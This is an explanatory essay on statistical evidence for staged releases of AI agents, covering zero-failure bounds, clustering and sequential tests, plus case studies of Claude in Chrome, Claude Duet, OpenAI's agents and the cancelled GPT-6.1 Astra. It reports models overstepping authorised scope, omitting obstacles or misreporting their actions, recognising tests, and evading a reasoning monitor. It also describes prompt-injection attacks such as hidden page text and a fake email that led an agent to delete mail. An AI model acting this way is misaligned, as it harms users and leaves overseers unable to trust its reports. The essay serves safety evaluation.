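The last step works because ln(1 − q) is approximately −q when q is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. It is not the best estimate of the rate, and the true rate could still be higher.

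The assistant made no unauthorised payments in 2,000 sandbox tasks, which gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on its rate of making them. If 200 users then give it 50 tasks each, a rate of 0.15% would produce an average of 15 unauthorised payments across the 10,000 tasks. A clean sandbox record doesn't rule out such payments in the trial, because an assistant that averages one per 2,000 tasks would have a 37% chance of completing the sandbox test without one.

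Even the figure of 15 holds only if real use is no harder than the sandbox. Zhao argues that a reliability claim applies only to a stated mix of tasks, which engineers call an operational profile. Suppose the assistant makes unauthorised payments in 0.01% of routine tasks and 1% of tasks that involve new bank details. If one sandbox task in 100 involves new bank details, the overall rate in the sandbox is about 0.02%. At a firm where one task in ten does, the same assistant's rate is 0.11%, more than five times as high.

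If the trial's 10,000 tasks are also clean, the bound falls to 0.03%. Where a clerk approves each payment, a task must count as clean only if the assistant never proposed an unauthorised payment, even one the clerk rejected.

The 95% confidence standard is only a convention. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets the standard by how much harm each kind of error would do, much as Montazerhodjat and Lo did for drugs. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and that the system is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A run of trials without failures then has to shift the odds toward safe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe system fails in 0.1% of trials and a safe one in 0.05%, that takes 9,204 trials. Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes only 2,995.

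### Why 10,000 tasks may count as 1,700

The rule of three treats every task as independent, but 50 tasks from one clerk are not. The clerk writes in the same style and pays the same suppliers, so if the first ten tasks go well, the next 40 probably will too. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of tasks by a design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks per user and ρ is the correlation between tasks from the same user. With 50 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 10,000 tasks then carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.18%. That is higher than the 0.15% from the sandbox, though the sandbox figure is also too low if the developers wrote those tasks from a few templates.

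Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly, for instance with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each user has a different failure rate. For the office assistant, that model gives a bound of about 0.09%, which is half the rough figure but still three times the 0.03% calculated without correlation. The developers also need a value for ρ, which they can't estimate from a trial without failures. They could use milder errors instead, such as drafts that the clerk had to correct, if these cluster similarly.

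Spreading the tasks over more people helps a great deal. If 1,000 users did ten tasks each, the rough correction would leave about 5,300 effective tasks and a bound of about 0.06%. But this would expose five times as many users, and everyone they deal with, to the assistant.

The developers should also apply the rule of three to users. If none of 200 users has had an unauthorised payment, up to 3/200, or 1.5%, of all users could still be in a group for whom the assistant regularly goes wrong. Such a group is plausible because *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that language models' failures on simple maths problems were strongly concentrated on a small subset of inputs. If the assistant's failures are similarly concentrated, a firm whose ordinary invoices trigger them could have problems every week while most other firms have none.

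### From 200 users to 100,000

If 100,000 users each give the assistant 50 tasks, it will handle five million tasks. For each trial with no unauthorised payments, the table shows how many such payments in those five million tasks would still be consistent with the trial's result.

| Clean record | 95% upper bound | Unauthorised payments in five million tasks, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 sandbox tasks | 0.15% | 7,500 |
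| 10,000 trial tasks, counted as independent | 0.03% | 1,500 |
| The same 10,000, with the rough correction | About 0.18% | About 9,000 |
| 300,000 independent tasks | 0.001% | 50 |

A trial needs 300,000 tasks without a failure to support a claim of no more than one failure in 100,000 tasks, because 3/300,000 is 0.001%. That is 30 times the planned trial, or 6,000 users with 50 tasks each, before any correction for clustering. Success rates close to 100% can make failures seem rarer than they are. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* gives the example of GPT-5.2-Thinking, which produced no violation in 99.9441% of cases on OpenAI's internal safety tests, a rate that still amounts to more than 500 failures per million queries.

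The rule of three can also help set how quickly a release grows. After a stage with no failures, the upper bound on the average number of failures in the next stage is three times the next stage's size divided by the previous stage's size. Going from 2,000 tasks to 10,000 is a fivefold increase, which gives the 15 payments. Going straight from 10,000 to five million is a 500-fold increase, which gives the 1,500. If each stage were only twice the size of the last, the bound would be six, and the assistant would get from 10,000 tasks to five million in nine steps. This works only if every stage has no failures and the tasks stay similar.

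### Failures and repeated looks

Few trials finish without a failure, and even one failure raises the number of tasks needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests systems trained by trial and error, calculates that it takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. At 95% confidence, a single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The office assistant's trial would need about 15,800 tasks to support a bound of 0.03% despite one unauthorised payment.

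Developers should watch the results as they arrive because they may have to stop the trial. Watching doesn't weaken the statistical evidence if they set the number of tasks beforehand and end the attempt at the first unauthorised payment. Repeated attempts, however, make it more likely that an unsafe assistant will pass by chance. Suppose an assistant makes unauthorised payments in 0.1% of tasks and promotion requires 3,000 clean tasks. It has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt. If the developers restart the trial after each failure with a change that doesn't fix the problem, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

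Developers who want several chances to promote the agent can divide the 5% risk of error among those chances. With five planned checks, each gets 1%, and the bound after n clean tasks becomes 4.6/n. They can instead use Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, which allows a decision after every task. The developers choose a failure rate they would accept, say 0.01%, and one they would reject, say 0.1%. After each task they calculate which rate fits the results better, and by how much. If they allow a 5% risk each of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the assistant, they can accept it after about 3,270 clean tasks. Each unauthorised payment adds about 2,560 tasks to that total, and two within the first 1,800 tasks are enough to reject the assistant.

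### What testing alone cannot show

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. To have an 80% chance of showing that they were 20% safer, the same 100 cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

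Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. It could provide evidence about more frequent events, since 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers. The office assistant's developers can likewise measure common errors well in a short trial, but a low rate of small errors doesn't guarantee a low rate of serious ones. To manage the remaining uncertainty, Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability.

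Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, replied that carmakers already have evidence about a car's safety before road testing begins. It comes from the car's design, simulation and checks on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car safely to a stop. If this evidence makes them 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million clean miles are enough to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

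The same method works for the office assistant. Suppose its developers designed it for a failure rate of 0.01% and want to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The method assumes the least favourable case that fits their beliefs, which is that the assistant either just meets the design goal or is just over the limit. If they start out 90% confident that it meets the goal, the odds are 9 to 1, and they need 19 to 1. Each clean task multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, so they need about 830 clean tasks, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. If they start out only 10% confident, they need about 5,700.

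This calculation holds only if the developers can justify their 90%. In the earlier worked example, only 49% of the agents that passed the laboratory test were fit for the field, and starting from 49% would require about 3,300 tasks, more than the rule of three requires. Strong prior confidence also helps little after a failure. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, after a single death, their method required 3.9 billion miles to support a claim that needed 1.15 billion with a neutral starting assumption.

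Statisticians disagree about how cautious the starting assumption should be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic bound can distort later decisions that rely on it. A developer who treats 0.15% as the assistant's expected failure rate might set aside far too much money for compensation. Zhao and colleagues prefer caution because a full set of prior beliefs can include unjustified optimistic assumptions. Caution seems safer when a developer is deciding whether its own agent should move to the next stage, while a candid estimate is more useful for planning the budget.

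Developers can also shorten a trial by proving mathematically that most inputs are safe and testing only the rest, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) proposes. The paper calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes three billion clean runs. Suppose a rule in the banking software makes unauthorised payments impossible except when a supplier's details have changed, which happens in 2% of tasks. A limit of one failure in 100,000 tasks overall then becomes one in 2,000 within that 2%. If the rule has no gaps, the developers would need 6,000 clean tasks of that kind instead of 300,000 ordinary ones, and they could stage many of the 6,000 in the sandbox.

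Another approach is to estimate how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, even when none has appeared, and extrapolate to larger numbers of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tried this on 7,725 requests and found that estimates from 30% of them closely matched the risks in the rest. But the requests were paraphrases of only 309 originals, so the 30% and the rest were unusually alike. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests collecting suitable requests through small trials with users, and also assumes that later requests will resemble earlier ones.

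### Updates that restart the count

Each of these calculations applies to one version of the agent in one set of conditions. Zhao lists several parts whose replacement can invalidate a claim, including the underlying model, its standing instructions, its filters and the documents it retrieves. Suppose the trial's users complete 2,000 tasks a week and the developers update the assistant every weekend. After five weeks without a failure, each of the five versions has been tested on only 2,000 tasks. The latest version therefore has a bound of 0.15%, the same as it would get from the sandbox. The bound would be 0.03% only if all 10,000 tasks had tested the same version.

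Some of the old version's record can count toward a new version if there is good reason to think that the update did no harm. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If its makers are certain that the next version is at least as safe, that version needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than double what the first version needed, because the strong evidence about the first version's design supports the new one only as far as the makers trust the update. The office assistant's developers might reach 99% for a reworded message, but are unlikely to for a new underlying model.

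### Attackers

A failure rate describes events that happen by chance, but attacks are deliberate. A fraudster who discovers that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in white text will send the same invoice to every firm that uses it. An attack that never appeared in 10,000 tasks could then succeed every time the next day. Zhao therefore treats security as needing its own argument, which a reliability claim can't replace.

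Attack tests also need to be counted differently. If an expert sends the assistant 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts this as one trial, because the messages aren't independent. A second trial means starting again with another tester who knows nothing of the first attempt. The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how often the same effort would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts would. If the campaign were equally likely to succeed against both, its failure wouldn't change the odds.

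The developers can measure how good their testers are by planting a known weakness in a copy of the assistant and counting how many independent teams find it. If only two teams in ten do, a failed attack on the real version is weak evidence that it is secure. Even excellent testers can't try methods that fraudsters haven't invented yet, so the payment limit and the phone check on new bank details should stay in place however well the trial goes.

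## How AI companies release agents in stages

Prompt injection, which could make the office assistant pay a fraudster, was also the main worry in one of the best-documented staged releases of an agent. In August 2025 Anthropic let 1,000 subscribers use its model Claude inside their web browsers, and in 2026 it opened the agent to every paying customer. OpenAI released a series of agents over the same period, and in September 2026 it cancelled a model it had planned to use in them. The companies timed some of these steps according to test results, but for others computing costs seem to have mattered at least as much.

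### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, reads web pages, clicks, types and fills in forms, using accounts its user is already logged in to. The attack rates in the table come from three different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 people on the Max plan, from a waitlist | Everyone on the Max plan | Everyone on a paid plan |
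| Authority | Asks before high-risk actions, with an experimental autonomous mode | No change announced | Acts without asking unless a safety check blocks it |
| Attacks that succeeded in tests | 11.2% | 1.4% with the newest model | 0% to 0.3% with the newest models |
| Stated reason for the step | To learn from real browsing | Better resistance to attacks | Confidence in the new defences |

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the agent on 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had no special protection. In one, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer called for deleting messages in the name of "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking. New safeguards cut the success rate to 11.2%. They also cut it from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of attacks designed for browsers,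 which included form fields that people can't see.

Anthropic ran these tests in autonomous mode, so the figures understate the protection for pilot users who kept the default settings. The agent asked them before it published or bought anything or shared personal data. Anthropic also blocked financial websites, looked for testers without sensitive or safety-critical set-ups, and advised them to avoid sites with legal or medical information. It gave a good reason for involving outsiders: internal tests couldn't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the attacks they encounter there.

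Anthropic said in advance that it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before it widened access. But it didn't set a number, so almost any improvement could have counted as enough.

The software developer Willison (2025) called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining why anyone would release such an agent without complete protection. The figure covers only deliberate attacks, so the share of ordinary tasks that go wrong would be far lower. The objection becomes more serious as the number of users grows, because total harm depends on both the number of attacks and the share that succeed.

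Before admitting all Max subscribers in November, Anthropic tested the agent with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks on Sonnet 4, which was available when the pilot began, succeeded 10.7% of the time with the original safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones. With the improved safeguards and a newer model, Opus 4.5, the rate was 1.4%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the safeguards, and Anthropic said the improvements informed its decision to expand access.

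A fall from 10.7% to 1.4% makes each attack about 7.6 times less likely to succeed. If every user faces attacks equally often, an agent with more than about 7,600 users would still suffer more successful attacks in total than it did with the original 1,000 at the higher rate. A larger user base is also a more attractive target. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

The 1.4% figure also depended heavily on who was attacking. By the time of general release, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, so the company switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. These attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, and 17.6% of the time without them, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Protections that had worked well against known techniques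 therefore made little difference against new ones. The conditions of the two tests were not identical, but Anthropic had warned in November that human researchers consistently find creative attacks that automated systems miss. A test with skilled people would have been better evidence for that month's decision.

With newer safeguards, including a check on each action before it runs, none of the stronger attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. These results are much better, but a rate of zero means little without the number of attempts. By the rule of three, even if 300 independent attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be 1%.

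When Anthropic made the agent generally available, it extended access to customers on cheaper plans and stopped requiring approval for every action, though users could switch manual approval back on. Because both changes came at once, any rise in wrong actions will be harder to trace to either one.

Anthropic has published almost no evidence from the pilot. It adds attacks that it detects in real use to its training library, so the early users presumably helped to improve the defences. But it did not say in either announcement how many attacks these users faced, how many tasks went wrong without an attacker, or how often users stopped the agent. Anthropic justified each expansion with evidence from attack tests, even though it had started the pilot because such tests were not enough.

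### Claude Duet

Anthropic's next agent is much closer to the invented office assistant. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an app for professionals and small business owners that monitors their connected accounts, sends a short brief each morning and keeps working on tasks while they are away. Anthropic opened it on 21 October 2026 as a research preview, with a waitlist for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States.

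Duet's authority depends on the action, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, explains.

| Kind of action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Making a payment or creating an account | The user must approve it every time |
| Sending a potentially sensitive message or deleting information | Duet asks for approval |
| Sharing health or financial details | The user must explicitly consent, and an instruction to send them can count |
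| Sharing passwords or full bank account numbers | Forbidden, even if the user asks |
| Trading securities or moving money between bank accounts | Forbidden, even with approval |

These rules reserve the strictest limits for actions that are hard to undo. An approval request shows what Duet proposes to do, where, and who will receive any message. The request appears outside the model, so hidden instructions on a web page can't answer it for the user. Duet also can't read passwords, because the user types them into a form that sends them straight to the browser. Anthropic considers approval fatigue a serious problem and expects to keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval.

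Much of the case for Duet relies on parts that Anthropic had already used elsewhere. The check on each action comes from its coding agent, the defences against prompt injection come from its browser research, and the design for handling passwords comes from a service for businesses. Each part has a track record, but under different conditions. A check trained to detect dangerous commands in a software project may be worse at detecting an email that promises a client too large a discount.

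Anthropic's own testers and an outside firm also tried to break into Duet, and the company pays members of the public who report security flaws. Penetration tests are good evidence of whether an attacker can take control of the system, but not of whether Duet will overlook an invoice or misunderstand a hurried instruction. The preview needs to test for those mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that during the preview its new check on outgoing messages may miss sensitive information or block harmless messages.

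A waitlist lets a company watch its early users closely and keep demand within what its computers can handle. The waitlist for Duet doesn't show which of these Anthropic needed more.

### From Operator to Dots

OpenAI has repeatedly introduced a new agent to some of its subscribers first and then offered it more widely.

| Date | Agent | Users, in order of access | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
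| January 2025 | Operator | Pro subscribers in the US | Uses a web browser and asks before important steps |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Pro, then Plus and Team | Adds research, code and connected apps |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Pro, Enterprise and Edu, then Plus and Business | Handles longer tasks and can run on a schedule |
| September 2026 | Dots | Pro, then Plus on 2 December | Contacts users with updates, as well as answering them |

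OpenAI released its agent Operator with unusually direct evidence about ordinary mistakes. The system card, a safety report published with the agent, described a trial of 100 typical tasks in which an early version without safeguards made 13 errors that caused some harm. Five were potentially severe or partly irreversible, such as sending an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before risky actions, which it did 92% of the time in tests. Developers of an office assistant could publish similar error and confirmation rates for payments.

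Later agents have mostly gone first to customers with more expensive subscriptions. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026 to Pro customers, large organisations and universities, and later to customers on the cheaper Plus plan. This order makes sense if an agent is expensive to run, but it is a poor way to choose people for a trial, because those who pay most for AI are likely to be experienced with it.

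Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave both computing cost and learning from use as reasons for limiting Dots at first. If cost is the obstacle, OpenAI can admit Plus users as soon as Dots become cheaper to run or it has more computers. If OpenAI still needs to learn whether Dots are safe, it should wait for particular results, even if it has enough computers. Because Altman gave both reasons, the move to Plus users in December could reflect evidence that Dots are safe, lower costs or both.

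OpenAI also changed the usage limits on its other agents that autumn. On 29 September it told some Pro subscribers that it would reduce their allowance for ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex. A month later it cancelled the reduction and doubled the allowance for those on the lower limit. These changes show that OpenAI was adjusting usage limits for reasons unrelated to any safety test, though they don't prove that a shortage of computing power held Dots back.

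The agent also changed during its first stage, so results from before and after 28 October come from different agents. On that date, OpenAI began letting Pro users in the US exchange text messages with their dots, and a dot could text its user first. A dot can exchange texts only with its own user, which closes one of the routes strangers could use to manipulate it.

Early trials of self-directed agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model produced destructive actions, which gave the company reason to be careful with such agents. For its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI included tests for potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. Before outsiders use the model, such tests can catch the kinds of damage their designers anticipated.

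### A new model reaches every agent at once

When a developer replaces the model underneath an agent, the new model takes over the old one's users, connected accounts and permissions. The decision to release a model is therefore also a decision about every agent that will run on it. OpenAI's releases between August and November 2026 included the clearest example of evidence stopping such a step, and also a puzzling decision to go ahead.

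On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a model it called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI took these steps because its tests had failed to exclude a danger, which is the right standard when a mistake could do great harm. It resumed a large training run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

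The model turned out to be in the "critical" category, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had strengthened its protections accordingly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the release began with selected organisations and then moved to paying users.

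Within hours of launching the model, OpenAI changed some of the evidence it had published with it. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of the launch announcement and found that the model's reported rate of false statements had dropped from 4.2% to 2%, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performed. The corrections may well be right, but they made the improvement look larger: the new model's rate went from about a third of the old one's to about a fifth. A company that uses such figures to decide whether to move to the next release stage should settle them before it does so.

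### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October and use it in ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. OpenAI had cancelled the release by 29 September.

In a statement to journalists, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next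 Astra model over safety worries*, adds that the model failed to tell people about actions it had or had not taken.

For an agent, these two faults make each other worse. Suppose the office assistant can't pay a supplier because the bank rejects the account number. It might overstep its authority by searching the firm's old mail for another account and paying that one. If it then reports only that the invoice is paid, the clerk has no reason to look for the mistake. If it reported what it had done, the firm would at least have a chance to recall the money.

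OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how the company tests for such behaviour. It has sections on whether the model complies with warnings and automatic reviews of its actions, whether it deceives users about coding work, and what it does when its search tool is broken. It also covers misbehaviour in realistic work environments and forecasts of misbehaviour based on replayed traffic from staff who use Codex. These tests happen before release, so the cancellation is a case in which internal testing worked.

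Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" when a task runs into friction. An agent that gives up whenever a website rejects a form is useless, but training it to persist may also teach it to look for ways around restrictions. This would explain how a model that OpenAI expected to work better without help could also be worse at respecting limits. For the same reason, a higher score for completed tasks should count towards promotion to the next release stage only if the agent completed them in permitted ways.

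OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and did not announce a later date. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times account that the model had fallen short of safety standards. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would investigate the failures and keep using the same base model for research. OpenAI still released smaller models with the same version number, including GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October (*GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API*, OpenAI, 2026).

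The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI had planned an upgrade for some time in October, so customers got theirs two to seven weeks late. The short delay was worth it to keep a model with known faults away from people's accounts. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, and here it kept that promise before any customer was affected.

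OpenAI also made the decision under unusual scrutiny. It had recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. These incidents made another failure more damaging, so it's hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped a launch when the company was under less scrutiny.

### Why GPT-6.2 Astra passed

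The cancelled model had a problem with honest reporting, and GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly better at it than GPT-6 Astra. In a summary reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says that its two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this fault, which it calls blocker deception. An office assistant with the same fault might report that it had processed the month's invoices without mentioning three that it couldn't open.

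There may be a good explanation, since leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than hiding an unauthorised action, and the new model may have been only slightly worse. But OpenAI compared each model with its predecessor without publishing a limit on how much worse a result could be. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether the standard changed.

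The similar scores on other tests are also less reassuring because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading with each model while the models become more capable, an unchanged score means that safety is getting worse. That inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how differently the model behaves when it recognises a test.

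Outside testing changed the model before release. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. With one layer of protection switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks meant to stop dangerous biological orders. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. This work concerned misuse, but the same arrangement would also help with an agent's ordinary failures, because it gave outsiders time to find a fault and test again after the developer fixed it.

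### OpenAI's reviews between stages

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, describes how the company controls a model from training onwards. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to staff and external deployment to customers, with a review before each move. The main concern differs at each stage.

During research, OpenAI tries to contain the model. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures came after the incident involving Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments were not enough by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that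 involves tools.

OpenAI tests how a model behaves before staff may use it. It introduced a blocking evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, which stops the release to staff if the result is bad. Testing this early matters because an agent with access to a company's own code and accounts can do serious damage without ever reaching a customer. Once staff are using the model, close monitoring gives OpenAI evidence from real work that a sandbox can't supply.

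Staff are still a poor substitute for unfamiliar users, so a good record with staff should justify only a small trial with outsiders. The results of that trial should determine how quickly to expand.

OpenAI describes external deployment as a single stage, although giving an agent to 50 customers is very different from giving it to millions. OpenAI often starts with a smaller group, as it did with GPT-6 Astra and Dots. Another review before release to everyone else would make the early users' experience a formal part of the decision to expand access.

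OpenAI also reviews the models it develops. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that these reviews can block a commercially important release, which is better evidence of their independence than any description of the process. But this is only one case, and outsiders learn little about models that narrowly pass.

### Criteria published in advance

OpenAI publishes some criteria before it applies them. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on the most dangerous capabilities, defines levels of capability in a few areas and links them to safeguards. These published definitions allowed OpenAI to say in August that it had not ruled out the "critical" level, and outsiders to understand what that meant. But OpenAI explains that the framework covers a limited number of capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. An agent could stay below every threshold and still make routine mistakes,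 such as regularly paying the wrong supplier.

OpenAI wants to go further for training and write full safety cases, although its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents these as an aspiration for now. Anthropic's aim of getting attack rates closer to zero at least concerned a risk to ordinary users of the agent, but it had no threshold. Neither approach gives a firm considering an office assistant the information it would most want, such as the highest rate of wrong payments the developer will tolerate before stopping the trial.

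A useful criterion could be short. In August 2025, Anthropic could have said that it would admit all Max subscribers once independent testers succeeded in fewer than 2% of attacks and pilot users had completed a stated number of tasks without a serious unauthorised action. It could still have changed its mind, but it would have had to explain why. A public threshold would also have made the choice of test more important, since an attack success rate of 1.4% would have met it but 16.7% would not.

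### What companies disclose, and who bears the risk

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about their agents than most developers do. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge and other universities, examined 30 widely used agents and found that only four had their own system cards. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The survey predates Duet and Dots. A missing report doesn't prove that a developer skipped the tests, but it does mean that customers can't check.

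Many developers rely on the system card for the underlying model, which is a poor substitute for documentation of the agent itself. The same model might draft emails in one product and send them in another, with different tools, permissions and safeguards.

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. A detailed list of successful attacks would help criminals until the developer had fixed every weakness, trial logs may contain customers' private messages, and competitors could copy a good test or defence. These reasons don't apply to basic counts, such as how many people took part, how many tasks the agent completed, how many actions users had to correct and how many serious incidents occurred. Drug and medical device trials report figures like these without publishing patients' records.

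The lack of such figures matters more when a product is labeled a "research preview." The label warns people that the product is unfinished, and those who join a waitlist choose to take some risk. Critics object that it can also pass the risk of an experiment to paying customers. In the Chrome pilot, Anthropic received subscription fees and information about attacks, while subscribers could lose emails if their agent obeyed a malicious message. Anthropic's warnings and default approval requests reduced that danger, but they also made users responsible for judging which websites were safe, which is hard even for experts. Clients whose emails the agent reads also bear some of the risk, though they did not join a waitlist.

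## The case to be made before the first outside user

Before giving an agent to its first outside user, a developer can write a safety case, a document explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Some older industries require companies to write one, and someone else then checks it for flaws. This goes further than the warning AI companies give research preview customers that the product may make mistakes.

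### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with one top claim, which the writers break into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. For the office assistant, the top claim might be that version 12 is safe enough for an eight-week trial at one firm, with a clerk approving every payment. A smaller claim might be that the assistant can't pay an account the firm hasn't verified by phone.

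The evidence for that smaller claim could be a record of forbidden payments that the bank's software refused. The writers also need an argument that connects the record to the claim. Here, the argument is that the rule runs in the bank's software, so it applies whatever the assistant tries. They also have to state their assumptions, such as that the assistant has no other way to pay.

A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the reasoning behind it. Suppose the reviewer finds the firm's credit card saved in the assistant's browser. The refused payments are still evidence, but the assumption is wrong. The developers can delete the card or weaken the claim, and they record what they did. A general list of doubts might not have led the reviewer to the card. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites work by Graydon suggesting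 that generic searches for defeaters may not replace an analysis of how a particular system can cause harm.

Many weak safety claims lack the connecting argument. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity whose agent reads donors' records and sends email. If the agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests, the charity might say that it saw no leak, that the agent passed the tests, that the agent will not leak in use, or that the agent cannot leak. Each statement needs stronger evidence than the one before, and people often move from the weakest to the strongest without noticing. The office assistant's 2,000 clean sandbox tasks support only the weaker kind of statement, and a claim that an agent cannot do something needs support like the bank's rule.

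Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers also state where a claim applies, by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the conditions it will work in. If the office assistant's developers leave the clerk outside the boundary, nobody has to answer for a clerk who stops checking, but if they include every supplier's email security, they have to answer for things they can't control. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) goes further and allows no evidence to carry over from one deployment to another. That seems too strict for a test of the bank's software, which would work the same way at a second firm, but about right for evidence that depends on the first firm's staff.

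### From nuclear power to AI

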